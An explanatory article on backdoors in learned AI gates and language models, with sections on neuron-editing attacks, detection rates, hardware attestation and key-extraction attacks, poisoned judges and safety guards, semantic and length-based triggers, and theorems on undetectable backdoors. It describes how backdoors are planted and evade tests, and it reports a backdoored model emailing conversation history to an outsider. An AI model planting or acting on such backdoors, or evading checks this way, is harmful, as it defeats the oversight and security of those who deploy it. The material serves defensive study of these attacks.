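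In one model with eight billion weights, the team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of the test contexts that contained the trigger, and in none of the more than 2,000 that didn't. The attack worked less often on a larger model, with success rates between 51% and 84%. Its scores on a mathematics test and a test of command-line tasks stayed close to the original's, so such tests alone would not have given an evaluator reason to suspect tampering. The experiments measured what the models predicted in recorded contexts, and didn't test whether agents acting freely would carry out the whole attack.

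Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus, the technique its researchers demonstrated, in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The company advises comparing every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that AI agents can spot such edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights.

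The study measured how well detectors work without the original. Two AI models each audited 114 edited and 103 unedited models, with up to two hours per model. The researchers also built a statistical detector that scores five properties of the neurons in the last such layer, including whether their weights are unusually large or small.

| Detector | Edited models it flagged | Unedited models it flagged | Remaining verdicts |
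|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 1% | Undecided on all the others, edited or not |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 2% | Called 41% of the edited models clean |
| Statistical detector | 91% | 10% | Called all the others clean |

These figures partly address an objection from Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam. He complained in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement, a short blog post titled *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. The research paper gives the detection and false-alarm rates.

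Kirkwood is still right on his other point, that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The team made all 114 edited models with Lazarus, from just three base models. The statistical detector flagged three of only 31 unedited models, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

Even at the measured rates, the detector would be awkward to use at scale. If one in every thousand models on a hub had such an edit, a scan of a thousand models would flag about 97 clean ones and, most likely, the edited one. Somebody would then have to check all of the flagged models, most obviously by comparing each with its base.

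That comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the base model, which the base publisher's signature helps verify. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the base, because the subtraction cancels it. It may also miss a backdoor that the vendor introduced by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, because such training, like clean training, can spread its changes over many weights and leave no small group of neurons that stands out.

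### Attestation and the key behind it

All these checks require the company to have the model's files. If the gate runs on a cloud provider's server, the company sees only the answers and has to trust the provider about which model produced them. *Attestation* replaces that trust with a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code or model is loaded. The hardware is usually a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

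1. The company sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The processor hashes the program as it loads it. The program can in turn hash the model's weights.
3. The hardware signs these hashes and the random number with its *attestation key*, which is supposed never to leave the chip.
4. The company checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and whether the hashes are the expected ones.

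The random number stops the provider from replaying an old statement made when the server was running the right model.

Hardware that holds an attestation key is also a signer, and it can fail in the same ways as other signers. Anyone who extracts the key from one genuine chip can sign false statements that the chip ran a particular piece of software. In October 2025, researchers published two attacks that extracted such keys.

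In the first attack, WireTap, a team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a homemade device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic of SGX, Intel's older protected environment. SGX on these servers encrypts deterministically, so the same value at the same memory address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. By watching the memory traffic during an ECDSA signature, the team could work out the secret nonce, and from it the signing key.

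Later that month, many of the same researchers published TEE.fail, which works on newer DDR5 memory and uses equipment that cost less than $1,000. It extended the attack to TDX, Intel's newer technology, and to AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The team also used stolen Intel keys to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, which run most large models. To confirm that a model is running in a protected environment, a customer needs valid statements from both the graphics processor and the main processor. A provider who forged the main processor's statement could run the model without protection and still pass the customer's check.

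Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. This is reasonable if the company is mainly worried about a remote hacker, who can't attach a device to the memory, but less comforting if it is worried about the cloud provider, whose staff can open the server.

A software update can't replace the memory encryption, which is part of the chip. Manufacturers can revoke a key once they know it has leaked, but a stolen key produces the same signatures as before, so they may never find out. In response, a group of companies that rely on this hardware set up Proof of Cloud, a public registry of processors that its members have confirmed are in proper data centres. A customer can then reject a valid statement from an unlisted chip, which might be in an attacker's possession. Customers have to trust the members' checks, which brings back some of the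 reliance on people that attestation was meant to remove.

### Proofs of correct inference

Cryptography offers a way to check the provider's computation without trusting its hardware. In *zero-knowledge machine learning*, the provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights *W*. Like a hash, the commitment fixes one particular set of weights, and it doesn't reveal them. For each input *x*, the provider then returns an answer *y* with a proof that

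*y* = *f*(*W*, *x*),

where *f* is the public architecture and *W* is the set of weights in the commitment. The company can verify the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test for a claimed product *AB* = *C*. The tester picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For example, take

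*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8] and *C* = [19 22; 43 50],

with semicolons between the rows. For *r* = (2, 3), *Br* is (28, 38) and *A*(*Br*) is (104, 236), which is also *Cr*. If the provider had claimed 23 in place of 22, the first entry of *Cr* would be 107 and the test would fail.

When the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong product passes the test with probability at most 1/*p*. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the test takes about 50 million. Practical proof systems combine related tests with cryptography that hides the weights, and use lookup tables for steps other than multiplication. They usually work with whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the model.

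Verifying a proof is fairly quick, but producing one is slow. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on a graphics processor, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The run would usually take about a second or less, so proving it took roughly a thousand times as long. A gate that answers only yes or no needs just one run per order, whereas a chatbot needs a new run for nearly every word it writes. A 15-minute delay might be acceptable for a large purchase.

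The company could also ask for proofs on a random sample of orders, if it chooses the sample after the provider has committed to its answers. If the provider had used the wrong model for 1% of orders, checking 300 random orders would have about a 95% chance of revealing this. Cheating on a single order among thousands would probably go undetected.

These proofs help protect against a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model or changes an answer to favour one customer, but not against a backdoor in the committed weights. When *x* contains the trigger, "approve" is the correct value of *f*(*W*, *x*), so the provider can honestly prove that result without knowing that the backdoor exists. Attestation has the same gap, because the hardware correctly reports the hash of the backdoored model. After a fraudulent purchase, either record can still help investigators by identifying the exact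 weights used to approve the order, and therefore which copy of the model to examine.

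## Backdoors in learned gates and why exact checks do not carry over

If a learned gate's backdoor was already in the weights when the vendor signed them, the company has to find it from how the gate behaves. This is much harder for a gate than for a signer or verifier, partly because the trigger can be something that comes up in ordinary business.

### Triggers made of meaning

Suppose the learned purchasing gate has a backdoor that makes it approve any payment described as part of an office move. An employee asks for a monitor, and a dishonest shop on the approved list returns an order for a $199 gift card, described as a thank-you for the relocation crew. The learned gate should block the order because a gift card isn't a monitor, but the mention of a move activates the backdoor and the gate approves it. The rule-based gate also approves it, since the shop is on the list and the amount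 is under $200.

This is a *semantic backdoor*, whose trigger is a meaning, topic or situation found in ordinary inputs rather than a fixed inserted string. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between triggers defined by particular tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) and triggers defined by the input's meaning. If the gate reacted only to the string "qz7v", a reviewer might notice it in the logs, a filter could delete it, and rewording the order would probably remove it. But an order can mention an office move in thousands of ways, none of which looks odd.

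Experiments show that such triggers can survive rewording. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to misbehave after the phrase "it looks like a duck". The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time after that phrase and 23.8% after "it quacks like a duck".

A backdoor can also respond to triggers the attacker did not plant. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, poisoned a model so that it would stop refusing harmful requests when any of various references to Joe Biden appeared. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then triggered the backdoor too, in up to 97% of tests. The model had apparently learned to respond to something like "prominent American politician".

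Semantic backdoors also exist in image classifiers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies them in these models, where earlier attacks had used green cars or cars with racing stripes as triggers. As with other backdoors, the attacker has reason to choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary data. For the purchasing gate, an office move would be a good trigger if the vendor's test orders seldom mentioned one.

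### Poisoned judges and guards

Language models already judge the actions of other agents, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such judges. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how easily training data can corrupt these judges. They trained a model with seven billion weights to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its examples so that a trigger would earn the top score. The triggers were a rare word, a writing style and a sentence structure.

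When the attacker had full control over the poisoned examples, the judge gave the top score to 94% of answers with the rare word, 88% of those with the sentence structure and 63% of those with the style. An unpoisoned judge gave it to between 0% and 5%. When the attacker could only put text on the web and could not choose how annotators scored it, the judge gave the top score in at most about 1% of cases.

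The same team also poisoned a *guard*, a small safety classifier that labels text safe or unsafe. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised the share of unsafe text it labelled safe from an already high 45% to 83.9% (a table in the same paper gives 82.9%). Its accuracy on ordinary text was 92.7% both before and after, so testing that accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning to the buyer.

A backdoor can require much less poisoned data, and its trigger can be the subject of a query. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a jailbreak classifier with 1% of its training data poisoned missed 87% of harmful queries that referred to a chosen subject, while an unpoisoned one missed 6%.

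These attacks don't always work. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in six language models they had set up as safety classifiers. On five of them, the strongest backdoor made the classifier label between 70% and 100% of harmful prompts safe, but on the sixth the figure was only 15%. The sixth model had been the easiest to corrupt in a different way, and nobody has a good explanation for why the backdoor worked so poorly on it.

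Tong and colleagues then tested three ways of spotting triggered inputs to the scoring judge. ONION flags words that make a text much less predictable. BKI flags words that cause an abrupt change in the model's internal activations. The third method uses a larger model to check whether the judge's written reasons fit its score.

| Method | Flagged with rare word | Flagged with style | Flagged with sentence structure | Clean inputs flagged |
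|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 94% | 81% | 79% | 81–83% |
| BKI | 0% | 0% | 53% | 20% |
| Reasons against score | 26% | 66% | 43% | 78% |

Only BKI's result for sentence structure is much better than guessing. ONION flagged many triggered inputs, but it flagged clean inputs almost as often. The larger model flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones.

Changing the judge worked better than inspecting its inputs. Further training on clean examples reduced the rare word's success rate from 94% to 6%, and averaging the judge's weights with those of another judge built from the same base model reduced it to zero. But for a judge that picks the better of two answers, averaging only reduced the success rate from 95% to 59%. The team didn't report results for these defences on the guard, so a company can't assume that either would repair a gate.

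### A trigger outside the words

Filters that look for suspicious content can't detect a backdoor that isn't triggered by content. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the attacker's answer whenever the input reached a certain length. Testers face the same difficulty as with a semantic backdoor, since every triggered input is ordinary text, but this trigger doesn't depend on what the text means.

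The attack is possible because a language model encodes the position of each token to keep track of word order, and those positions carry information about length. In short texts, stretching the spacing between positions activated the backdoor as if the texts were long. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, 99.5% of the long inputs got the attacker's answer, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. The trigger can also occur without an attacker present. In one test with ordinary conversations of more than 700 tokens, the model tried to email the conversation history to an outsider in about three cases out of four.

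The team tried three existing defences, on a backdoor that activated at 90 tokens or more.

- **ONION** removed out-of-place words, which shortened the inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average. The attack's success fell from 100% to 90.5%, but only because some inputs had slipped below the threshold.
- **BAIT**, which searches for outputs that a model produces suspiciously readily, found nothing related to the backdoor.
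- **STRIP** mixes unrelated text into an input many times and checks whether the answers vary as much as they should. Each mixture added about 60 tokens. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens therefore ended up well past the threshold, and the variation in the answers (measured as entropy) dropped to 0.01, against 0.79 for a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models were nearly the same, at 1.04 and 0.98.

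STRIP thus detected the backdoor by chance. If the attacker had set the threshold at 500 tokens, adding 60 tokens to a short text would not have exposed it.

Wen and colleagues don't claim that their backdoor is undetectable. Anyone who suspects a length trigger can write versions of the same text at different lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers. As with patterned nonces, the test is easy once somebody has thought of the pattern. The researchers tested classification and assistant tasks, not gates, but a gate built on the same kind of model encodes positions in the same way.

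### Proofs need a specification

Each of the exact checks described earlier depends on a fact about signatures, hashes or arithmetic that isn't true of a gate that judges free text. Losing those checks doesn't make detection impossible, and better detectors may well appear. Goldwasser and colleagues proved detection impossible, but only for particular models and testers.

A machine-checked proof, like those for SymCrypt, requires somebody to specify the right answer for every input. For the purchasing gate, they would have to write down exactly which proposals fit each request an employee might type. A company that could do this would use the specification as a rule-based gate and wouldn't need a model.

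The gate's written instructions are no substitute, because applying them takes judgement. The instructions might be to approve purchases that serve the employee's purpose, but someone would still have to decide whether a gift card does, and the company bought the gate to make that decision. A proof that the software runs the gate's weights correctly would not help either, because it would be just as valid for a poisoned gate, as with the proofs of inference described earlier.

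Known-answer tests only require people to agree on the right verdict for each test case, but the tests cover no other cases.

### Algebraic tests need a relation between answers

The linearity test and self-correction both rely on a law that connects a function's answers on different inputs, such as *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). Nobody knows how to split an order for a gift card into random orders so that a learned gate's verdicts on them add up to the correct verdict on the original order.

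The closest equivalent to such a law is that two texts with the same meaning should get the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six widely available guards with no known tampering. They reworded responses, used a language model to discard any version whose meaning had changed, and compared the guards' scores. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently scored unsafe had at least one rewording that it labelled safe. Under 1% of the responses confidently scored safe had a rewording labelled unsafe.

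A tester who treated every broken relation as evidence of tampering would therefore reject all six guards. Pinneri and Louizos also retrained the guards to be more consistent, which cut the share of responses with a flipped label, averaged over confident and borderline cases, from 28–51% to 7–25%. This helps users, but an exact test needs a relation that honest components never break.

Even if further training did produce a perfectly consistent gate, a semantic backdoor could still pass the test, because a rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the trigger. The poisoned gate wrongly approves the gift card for the relocation crew, and it wrongly approves the same card when it is described as a present for the people moving the desks. Rewording would be a useful test if the trigger were a fixed string, since it usually removes the string and so changes the verdict.

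### Comparison needs one right answer

Comparing two verifiers on live orders works because each order has one correct answer. Two learned gates can disagree even when neither has been tampered with, because their makers chose different policies. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that safety datasets and guards follow conflicting policies, and adds a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the policy.

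The effect on measured accuracy is large. When the team's biggest guard counted controversial prompts as unsafe, its F1 score was 91.4 on a strict dataset and 68.8 on a permissive one. Counting them as safe changed the scores to 76.0 and 81.3. F1 combines how many unsafe prompts a guard catches with how often its alarms are right, and its maximum is 100. The guard's weights were the same in both cases, so neither set of verdicts is a sign of tampering.

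Assume, generously, that everybody agrees on the right verdicts and that two honest gates are each right 98% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

0.98 · 0.02 + 0.02 · 0.98 = 0.0392.

On a million proposals, that is about 39,200 disagreements. If one gate is poisoned and an attacker gets ten fraudulent orders past it, the total rises to about 39,210. Chance alone moves the total up or down by about 200, so an increase of ten doesn't reveal the attack.

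A company could have people read the disagreements, but at one minute each this would take about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work. If they read a random thousand instead, they would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and any they did see would look like the gate's ordinary mistakes.

| | Two signature verifiers | Two learned gates, 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreements in a million | None, if the signatures are well formed | About 39,200 |
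| After ten successful attacks | 10 | About 39,210 |
| What one disagreement shows | One verifier is faulty or corrupted | Very little |

The result doesn't depend heavily on these assumptions. Gates trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, but even if half of each gate's errors were shared, there would still be 20,000 disagreements, far more than the ten. Accuracy of 98% is also optimistic. In the Qwen Team's comparison, guards had average F1 scores between 70 and 90 on English prompts. F1 scores don't convert directly into accuracy, but two gates that were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would disagree on 180,000 proposals in a million.

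Requiring both gates to approve would still offer some protection, because the second would probably block most of the fraudulent orders. But the company would also reject about 4% of legitimate orders, and it wouldn't know that one of its gates had a backdoor.

A single forged signature that a verifier accepts proves that the verifier is broken, but an input that flips a learned gate's verdict proves little about the gate. On one of the poisoned safety classifiers that Hughes and colleagues built, 97% of random candidate words turned "unsafe" into "safe". That classifier was plainly unfit for use, but nobody could have told from these flips which word the attacker had planted as the trigger.

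### Random tests need the right inputs

A tester of modular multiplication can draw numbers uniformly at random and learn something definite about every part of the input range. For the purchasing gate, random strings of letters would be useless, so the tester has to choose realistic proposals, such as last year's orders. If the company didn't move offices last year, those orders can't reveal the backdoor, however many the tester uses.

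Including the topic in the test orders isn't enough either. Most orders for an office move are legitimate, so the poisoned gate is right to approve them. The backdoor causes an error only when an order mentions a move and should be blocked. If one order in a thousand mentions a move, and one in a hundred of those should be blocked, the backdoor causes one error in 100,000 orders. By the 3/*p* rule, the tester would need about 300,000 orders with known correct verdicts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. A gate that is 98% accurate would make about 6,000 ordinary errors on the same orders.

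The search becomes easy if the tester guesses the topic. They could write 20 office-move orders that plainly should be blocked. A clean gate with a 2% error rate would rarely approve more than one, while the poisoned gate would approve nearly all of them. But the list of possible topics is endless, and the trigger may be something other than a topic, such as length.

Semantic triggers tend to spread to related subjects, which helps the tester. A tester who tried Barack Obama's name would have found the backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted with Joe Biden's. Testing a few hundred broad subjects, each with some orders that should be blocked, might therefore find more backdoors than that number suggests. It would be less likely to find a backdoor if the attacker had trained the gate on near misses, for example by teaching it to ignore office moves and react only to moves abroad.

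### Gates that meet some of the conditions

The argument applies in full only to gates that judge free text, and a company can often give its gate a narrower job. Suppose a model only has to assign each of the 5,000 items in a fixed catalogue to a spending category. At 1,000 tests a second, the company can test every possible input in five seconds. People can then correct the answers and store them in a table. The table is an exact function with a complete specification, and the company no longer needs the model when orders come in.

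This stops working once shops can write their own descriptions. A 20-word description drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

A fixed input format also helps by limiting where a trigger can be. If the gate receives only the item's catalogue number, the amount and a purpose chosen from a list of 30, nobody can add a remark about a relocation crew. A tester can also change one field at a time and see whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't. If "office move" is among the 30 purposes, the tester will reach it without guessing.

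The format would also have to fix the length of the text to stop a length trigger. Filling short inputs with blank tokens that the model ignores wouldn't be enough, because Wen and colleagues found that such padding had no effect on the backdoor. Each field the company removes to block a trigger also takes away information the gate could use to judge whether a purchase makes sense, such as an honest explanation for an unusual order.

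A rule-based gate meets all the conditions, since its answer to every input is fixed in advance and a second implementation must agree with it. It can't check whether a gift card serves the employee's purpose, but it can limit the losses from a poisoned gate. If the rules cap spending at $200 an order and $1,000 a month, an attacker who knows the trigger can take at most $1,000 a month, however many orders the learned gate approves. The company should therefore write rules for everything it can state exactly and use the learned gate only for the rest.

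Access to the training process can also make up for the missing specification. Berta and colleagues consider a consumer authority that secretly tests a company offering to train models for customers. The authority chooses the training data and knows the training method. It trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some poisoned, and checks whether the company's model differs from the clean ones by more than clean models usually differ from each other. In their experiments on image classifiers, this test often separated clean from poisoned models completely.

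The company with the purchasing gate could do the same only if its vendor disclosed the data and the method. It would also have to trust the data. If somebody had poisoned the examples before the vendor collected them, the company's supposedly clean models would learn the same backdoor, and the vendor's gate would look normal compared with them.

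## What has been proved about detecting backdoors in models

Nobody has proved that backdoors in learned gates are undetectable in general. Each theorem assumes a particular kind of model, a particular way of planting the backdoor and a tester with particular powers, and changing one of these can reverse the answer. Several theorems rule out detection by any *feasible* test, meaning one that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). By contrast, a result from October 2026 shows that if an attacker can teach a model a trigger by poisoning labels, a defender with enough examples of the trigger can learn it too.

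### A signature check inside a classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that black-box tests can't detect. The trainer adds the same kind of hidden signature check used in a corrupted verifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the backdoor overrides the classifier's answer. Testers can't find an input that triggers the backdoor without forging a signature.

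The theorem assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It holds for every training procedure, so a language model is as exposed as a simple loan classifier. But the attacker needs room in the input for a signature that won't change the input's meaning. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes long, or 128 characters in hexadecimal. A shop could fit that in a long reference field, but not in a form that accepts only a catalogue number, an amount and a purpose from a list.

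The theorem also limits what robustness tests can establish. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to flip a classifier's answer. Suppose a training method guaranteed classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could instead return a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no feasible black-box test could distinguish it from a robust one.

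Someone who can read the model has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such a tester, but they showed that a four-layer neural network can verify some lattice-based signatures, so the check need not make a deep network any deeper. An auditor who found the check would also find the public key, and the company could then run the check itself to recognise every triggered input.

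### A backdoor in the training randomness

For one simple family of models, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even white-box testing fails. These models use *random Fourier features*, which are cosines of random combinations of the input. The model adds them up with weights:

score(**x**) = *w*₁ cos(2π(**g**₁ · **x** + *b*₁)) + … + *wₘ* cos(2π(**g***ₘ* · **x** + *bₘ*)).

A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. The trainer draws the entries of each list **g***ᵢ* from a normal distribution and each *bᵢ* uniformly between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts only the weights *wᵢ*.

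A dishonest trainer can follow this procedure exactly, use the right data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The trainer picks a secret list **s** and draws each **g***ᵢ* so that **g***ᵢ* · **s** is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding **s** to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the whole score.

For example, take **s** = (1, 1), **g**₁ = (0.3, 1.2) and **g**₂ = (−0.9, 0.4), so that **g**₁ · **s** = 1.5 and **g**₂ · **s** = −0.5. Let both weights be 1 and both *bᵢ* be 0.

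- For **x** = (0.2, 0.5), the score is cos(2π · 0.66) + cos(2π · 0.02) = −0.536 + 0.992 = 0.456.
- For **x** + **s** = (1.2, 1.5), it is cos(2π · 2.16) + cos(2π · (−0.48)) = 0.536 − 0.992 = −0.456.

The pattern is easy to spot in lists this short, but with hundreds of entries per list, the tampered lists lie in thin parallel layers that show up only along the direction of **s**. Telling such layers from ordinary normal draws is a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that a feasible method for solving it would let a quantum computer find nearly shortest vectors in any *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that this lattice problem is hard in the worst case. If so, a tester with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers can still do no better than guess.

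A customer could therefore demand a proof that the vendor ran the training algorithm correctly, and the vendor could honestly supply one. The proof would help only if it also covered how the random numbers were generated. Otherwise, the customer would be in much the same position as users of Dual_EC_DRBG, who couldn't tell from its two points whether anyone knew the secret relation between them.

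An attacker who uses this backdoor risks exposing **s**, because anyone who sees an input both before and after activation can subtract one from the other to find it. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first set of random numbers never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That construction's undetectability depends on how hard it is to find a planted sparse pattern in random data. They call their white-box results a proof of concept, because developers normally train every layer.

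### Tests with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the random-feature backdoor is of little use to its owner, because an outsider can feasibly find stronger adversarial examples than the secret provides. Their own construction, from July 2026, gives its owner a provable advantage and works in deep networks that satisfy three constraints.

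1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of *n* numbers, by a matrix **A** to get a shorter list of *m* numbers. The entries of **A** are normal draws, and training never changes them.
2. The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only by bounded factors.
3. The inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

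The secret is a list **z** of plus and minus ones for which **Az** is almost zero. Since **A**(**x** + **z**) = **Ax** + **Az**, the first layer gives almost the same result for **x** + **z** as for **x**, and so does the rest of the network. Adding **z** therefore changes every number in the input while keeping the output almost the same, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor flips the answer after a small change to the input. If a system approves documents by comparing the network's output with that of an approved original, the attacker could get an altered version accepted.

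To plant the backdoor, the trainer first sets each of the *n* entries of **z** to 1 or −1 by coin toss, then draws each row of **A** from those whose product with **z** is almost zero. For **z** = (1, −1, 1, 1), one such row is (0.9, 1.3, −0.2, 0.6), because 0.9 − 1.3 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0. The row looks like any other four draws from a normal distribution. Finding a suitable **z** from **A** is infeasible if lattice problems are hard.

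The guarantee against detection uses the *total variation distance* between clean and backdoored models, which is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between the two. If a coin toss decides which model a tester receives, then, however long the tester computes,

probability of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + (total variation distance)/2.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. For a network that compresses a million numbers to a thousand, √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.03. If those factors are ignored, even a tester with unlimited computing power would be right at most about 52% of the time.

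The distance is above zero because some matrices have more suitable lists **z** than others, and the planting method draws those matrices more often. The proof shows that the number of suitable lists is rarely far from its average. Adding up the squares of all the entries of **A** detects the remaining bias about as well as any test could. Planting removes nearly all variation along **z** from each row, which lowers the expected total by about *m*.

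Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with *n* = 784 and *m* = 256. A classifier that used the network's output was correct about 89% of the time, so the constraints still allow a useful model. But *m* is not small compared with *n*. The squares of a clean matrix's entries have an expected sum of 784 · 256 = 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634, and planting the backdoor lowers the sum by about 256. Adding up the squares would identify the backdoored model about 58% of the time, and other tests might do better.

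*Backdoor strength* measures the advantage of knowing **z**. It compares how close together two different inputs' outputs can get:

strength = (smallest distance an outsider can feasibly reach) / (largest distance the owner of **z** gets).

The secret is useful only if this exceeds 1. By the theorem, it is roughly 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by a further factor that depends on how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Compressing a million numbers to a thousand gives about 2⁹⁸⁵ before dividing by that last factor. But for the clothing model, 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8 and √(*nm*) is 448, so the theorem does not guarantee any advantage at that size.

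The trainer can make the backdoor stronger by choosing rows whose product with **z** is even closer to zero. In tests with *n* = 100 and *m* between 10 and 30, the planted list gave an **Az** of length around 10⁻¹⁰, while three other algorithms got no lower than 0.03. A standard statistical test, reported for only one matrix, found nothing unusual in its rows. But the total variation bound no longer applies to backdoors this strong, and a tester with unlimited computing power could tell the models apart. It is not known whether a feasible test could do so.

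Language models are far from satisfying the constraints. Their text is made of discrete tokens, which satisfies the third, but their first layer is a table of learned vectors, and nothing keeps the later layers bi-Lipschitz. A yes-or-no gate can't satisfy the second constraint, because it maps very different inputs to the same answer. Undetectability would still hold without the second constraint, since it depends only on how the trainer drew the first layer, but the proof that outsiders can't find matching inputs would fail.

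### Closer to language models

Some backdoor constructions apply to models closer to those in use, but their guarantees are weaker or less practical. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box results to a class of language models using *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits in that work, and that the method is far too slow to use. Two constructions from 2026, by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues, target realistic image classifiers. They rely on computational hardness or on experiments, so a tester with unlimited computing power might still detect the backdoors.

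Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They aimed for *unelicitability*, meaning that even someone with all the weights can't feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, because comparing the model with its declared base model could well reveal the added circuit, and a company could then reject the model without learning the trigger.

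### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

If a company can recognise a trigger in an incoming order, it doesn't need to know whether its gate has a backdoor. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this task as a game.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an honest function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input *t* from that source as the trigger.
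3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*′ from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *t*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with a random input or *f*′ with *t*. The defender has the function's full code and must decide which pair it is.

If the attacker knew *t* from the start, defence could be hopeless even for a very simple class, such as one where every function approves exactly one input. The attacker could choose an *f* that approves only *t* and an *f*′ that approves only another random input. Either way, the defender would see a function that approves one random input, together with an unrelated input that it blocks, and could only guess which function it had been given.

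Picking the trigger at random prevents this, but it is also the main way the game differs from real attacks. A dishonest vendor would choose a convenient trigger, such as an office move. A defence that works in the game therefore might not protect the purchasing gate.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Gates that approve every amount up to some limit have a VC dimension of 1, because no such gate approves $200 and blocks $100. For VC dimension *d*, the best defender's probability of losing is proportional to *d*ε until it reaches one half, which is no better than guessing.

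The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's own answers, and uses only these examples to predict the answer on the input in question. Because *f* and *f*′ differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, each batch has at least a four in five chance of containing no inputs on which they differ. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a trigger.

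When *d* = 10 and ε is one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 0.015% of games. The method is related to self-correction, but it only requires a class of functions simple enough to learn from examples, not an algebraic law. Learning and defence become possible at about the same point because the VC dimension determines both.

The guarantee is of little use for large models, because a neural network's VC dimension typically grows with its number of weights. In a model with billions of weights, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion for the guarantee to apply. The office-move backdoor causes one error in 100,000 orders, which is much too often. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

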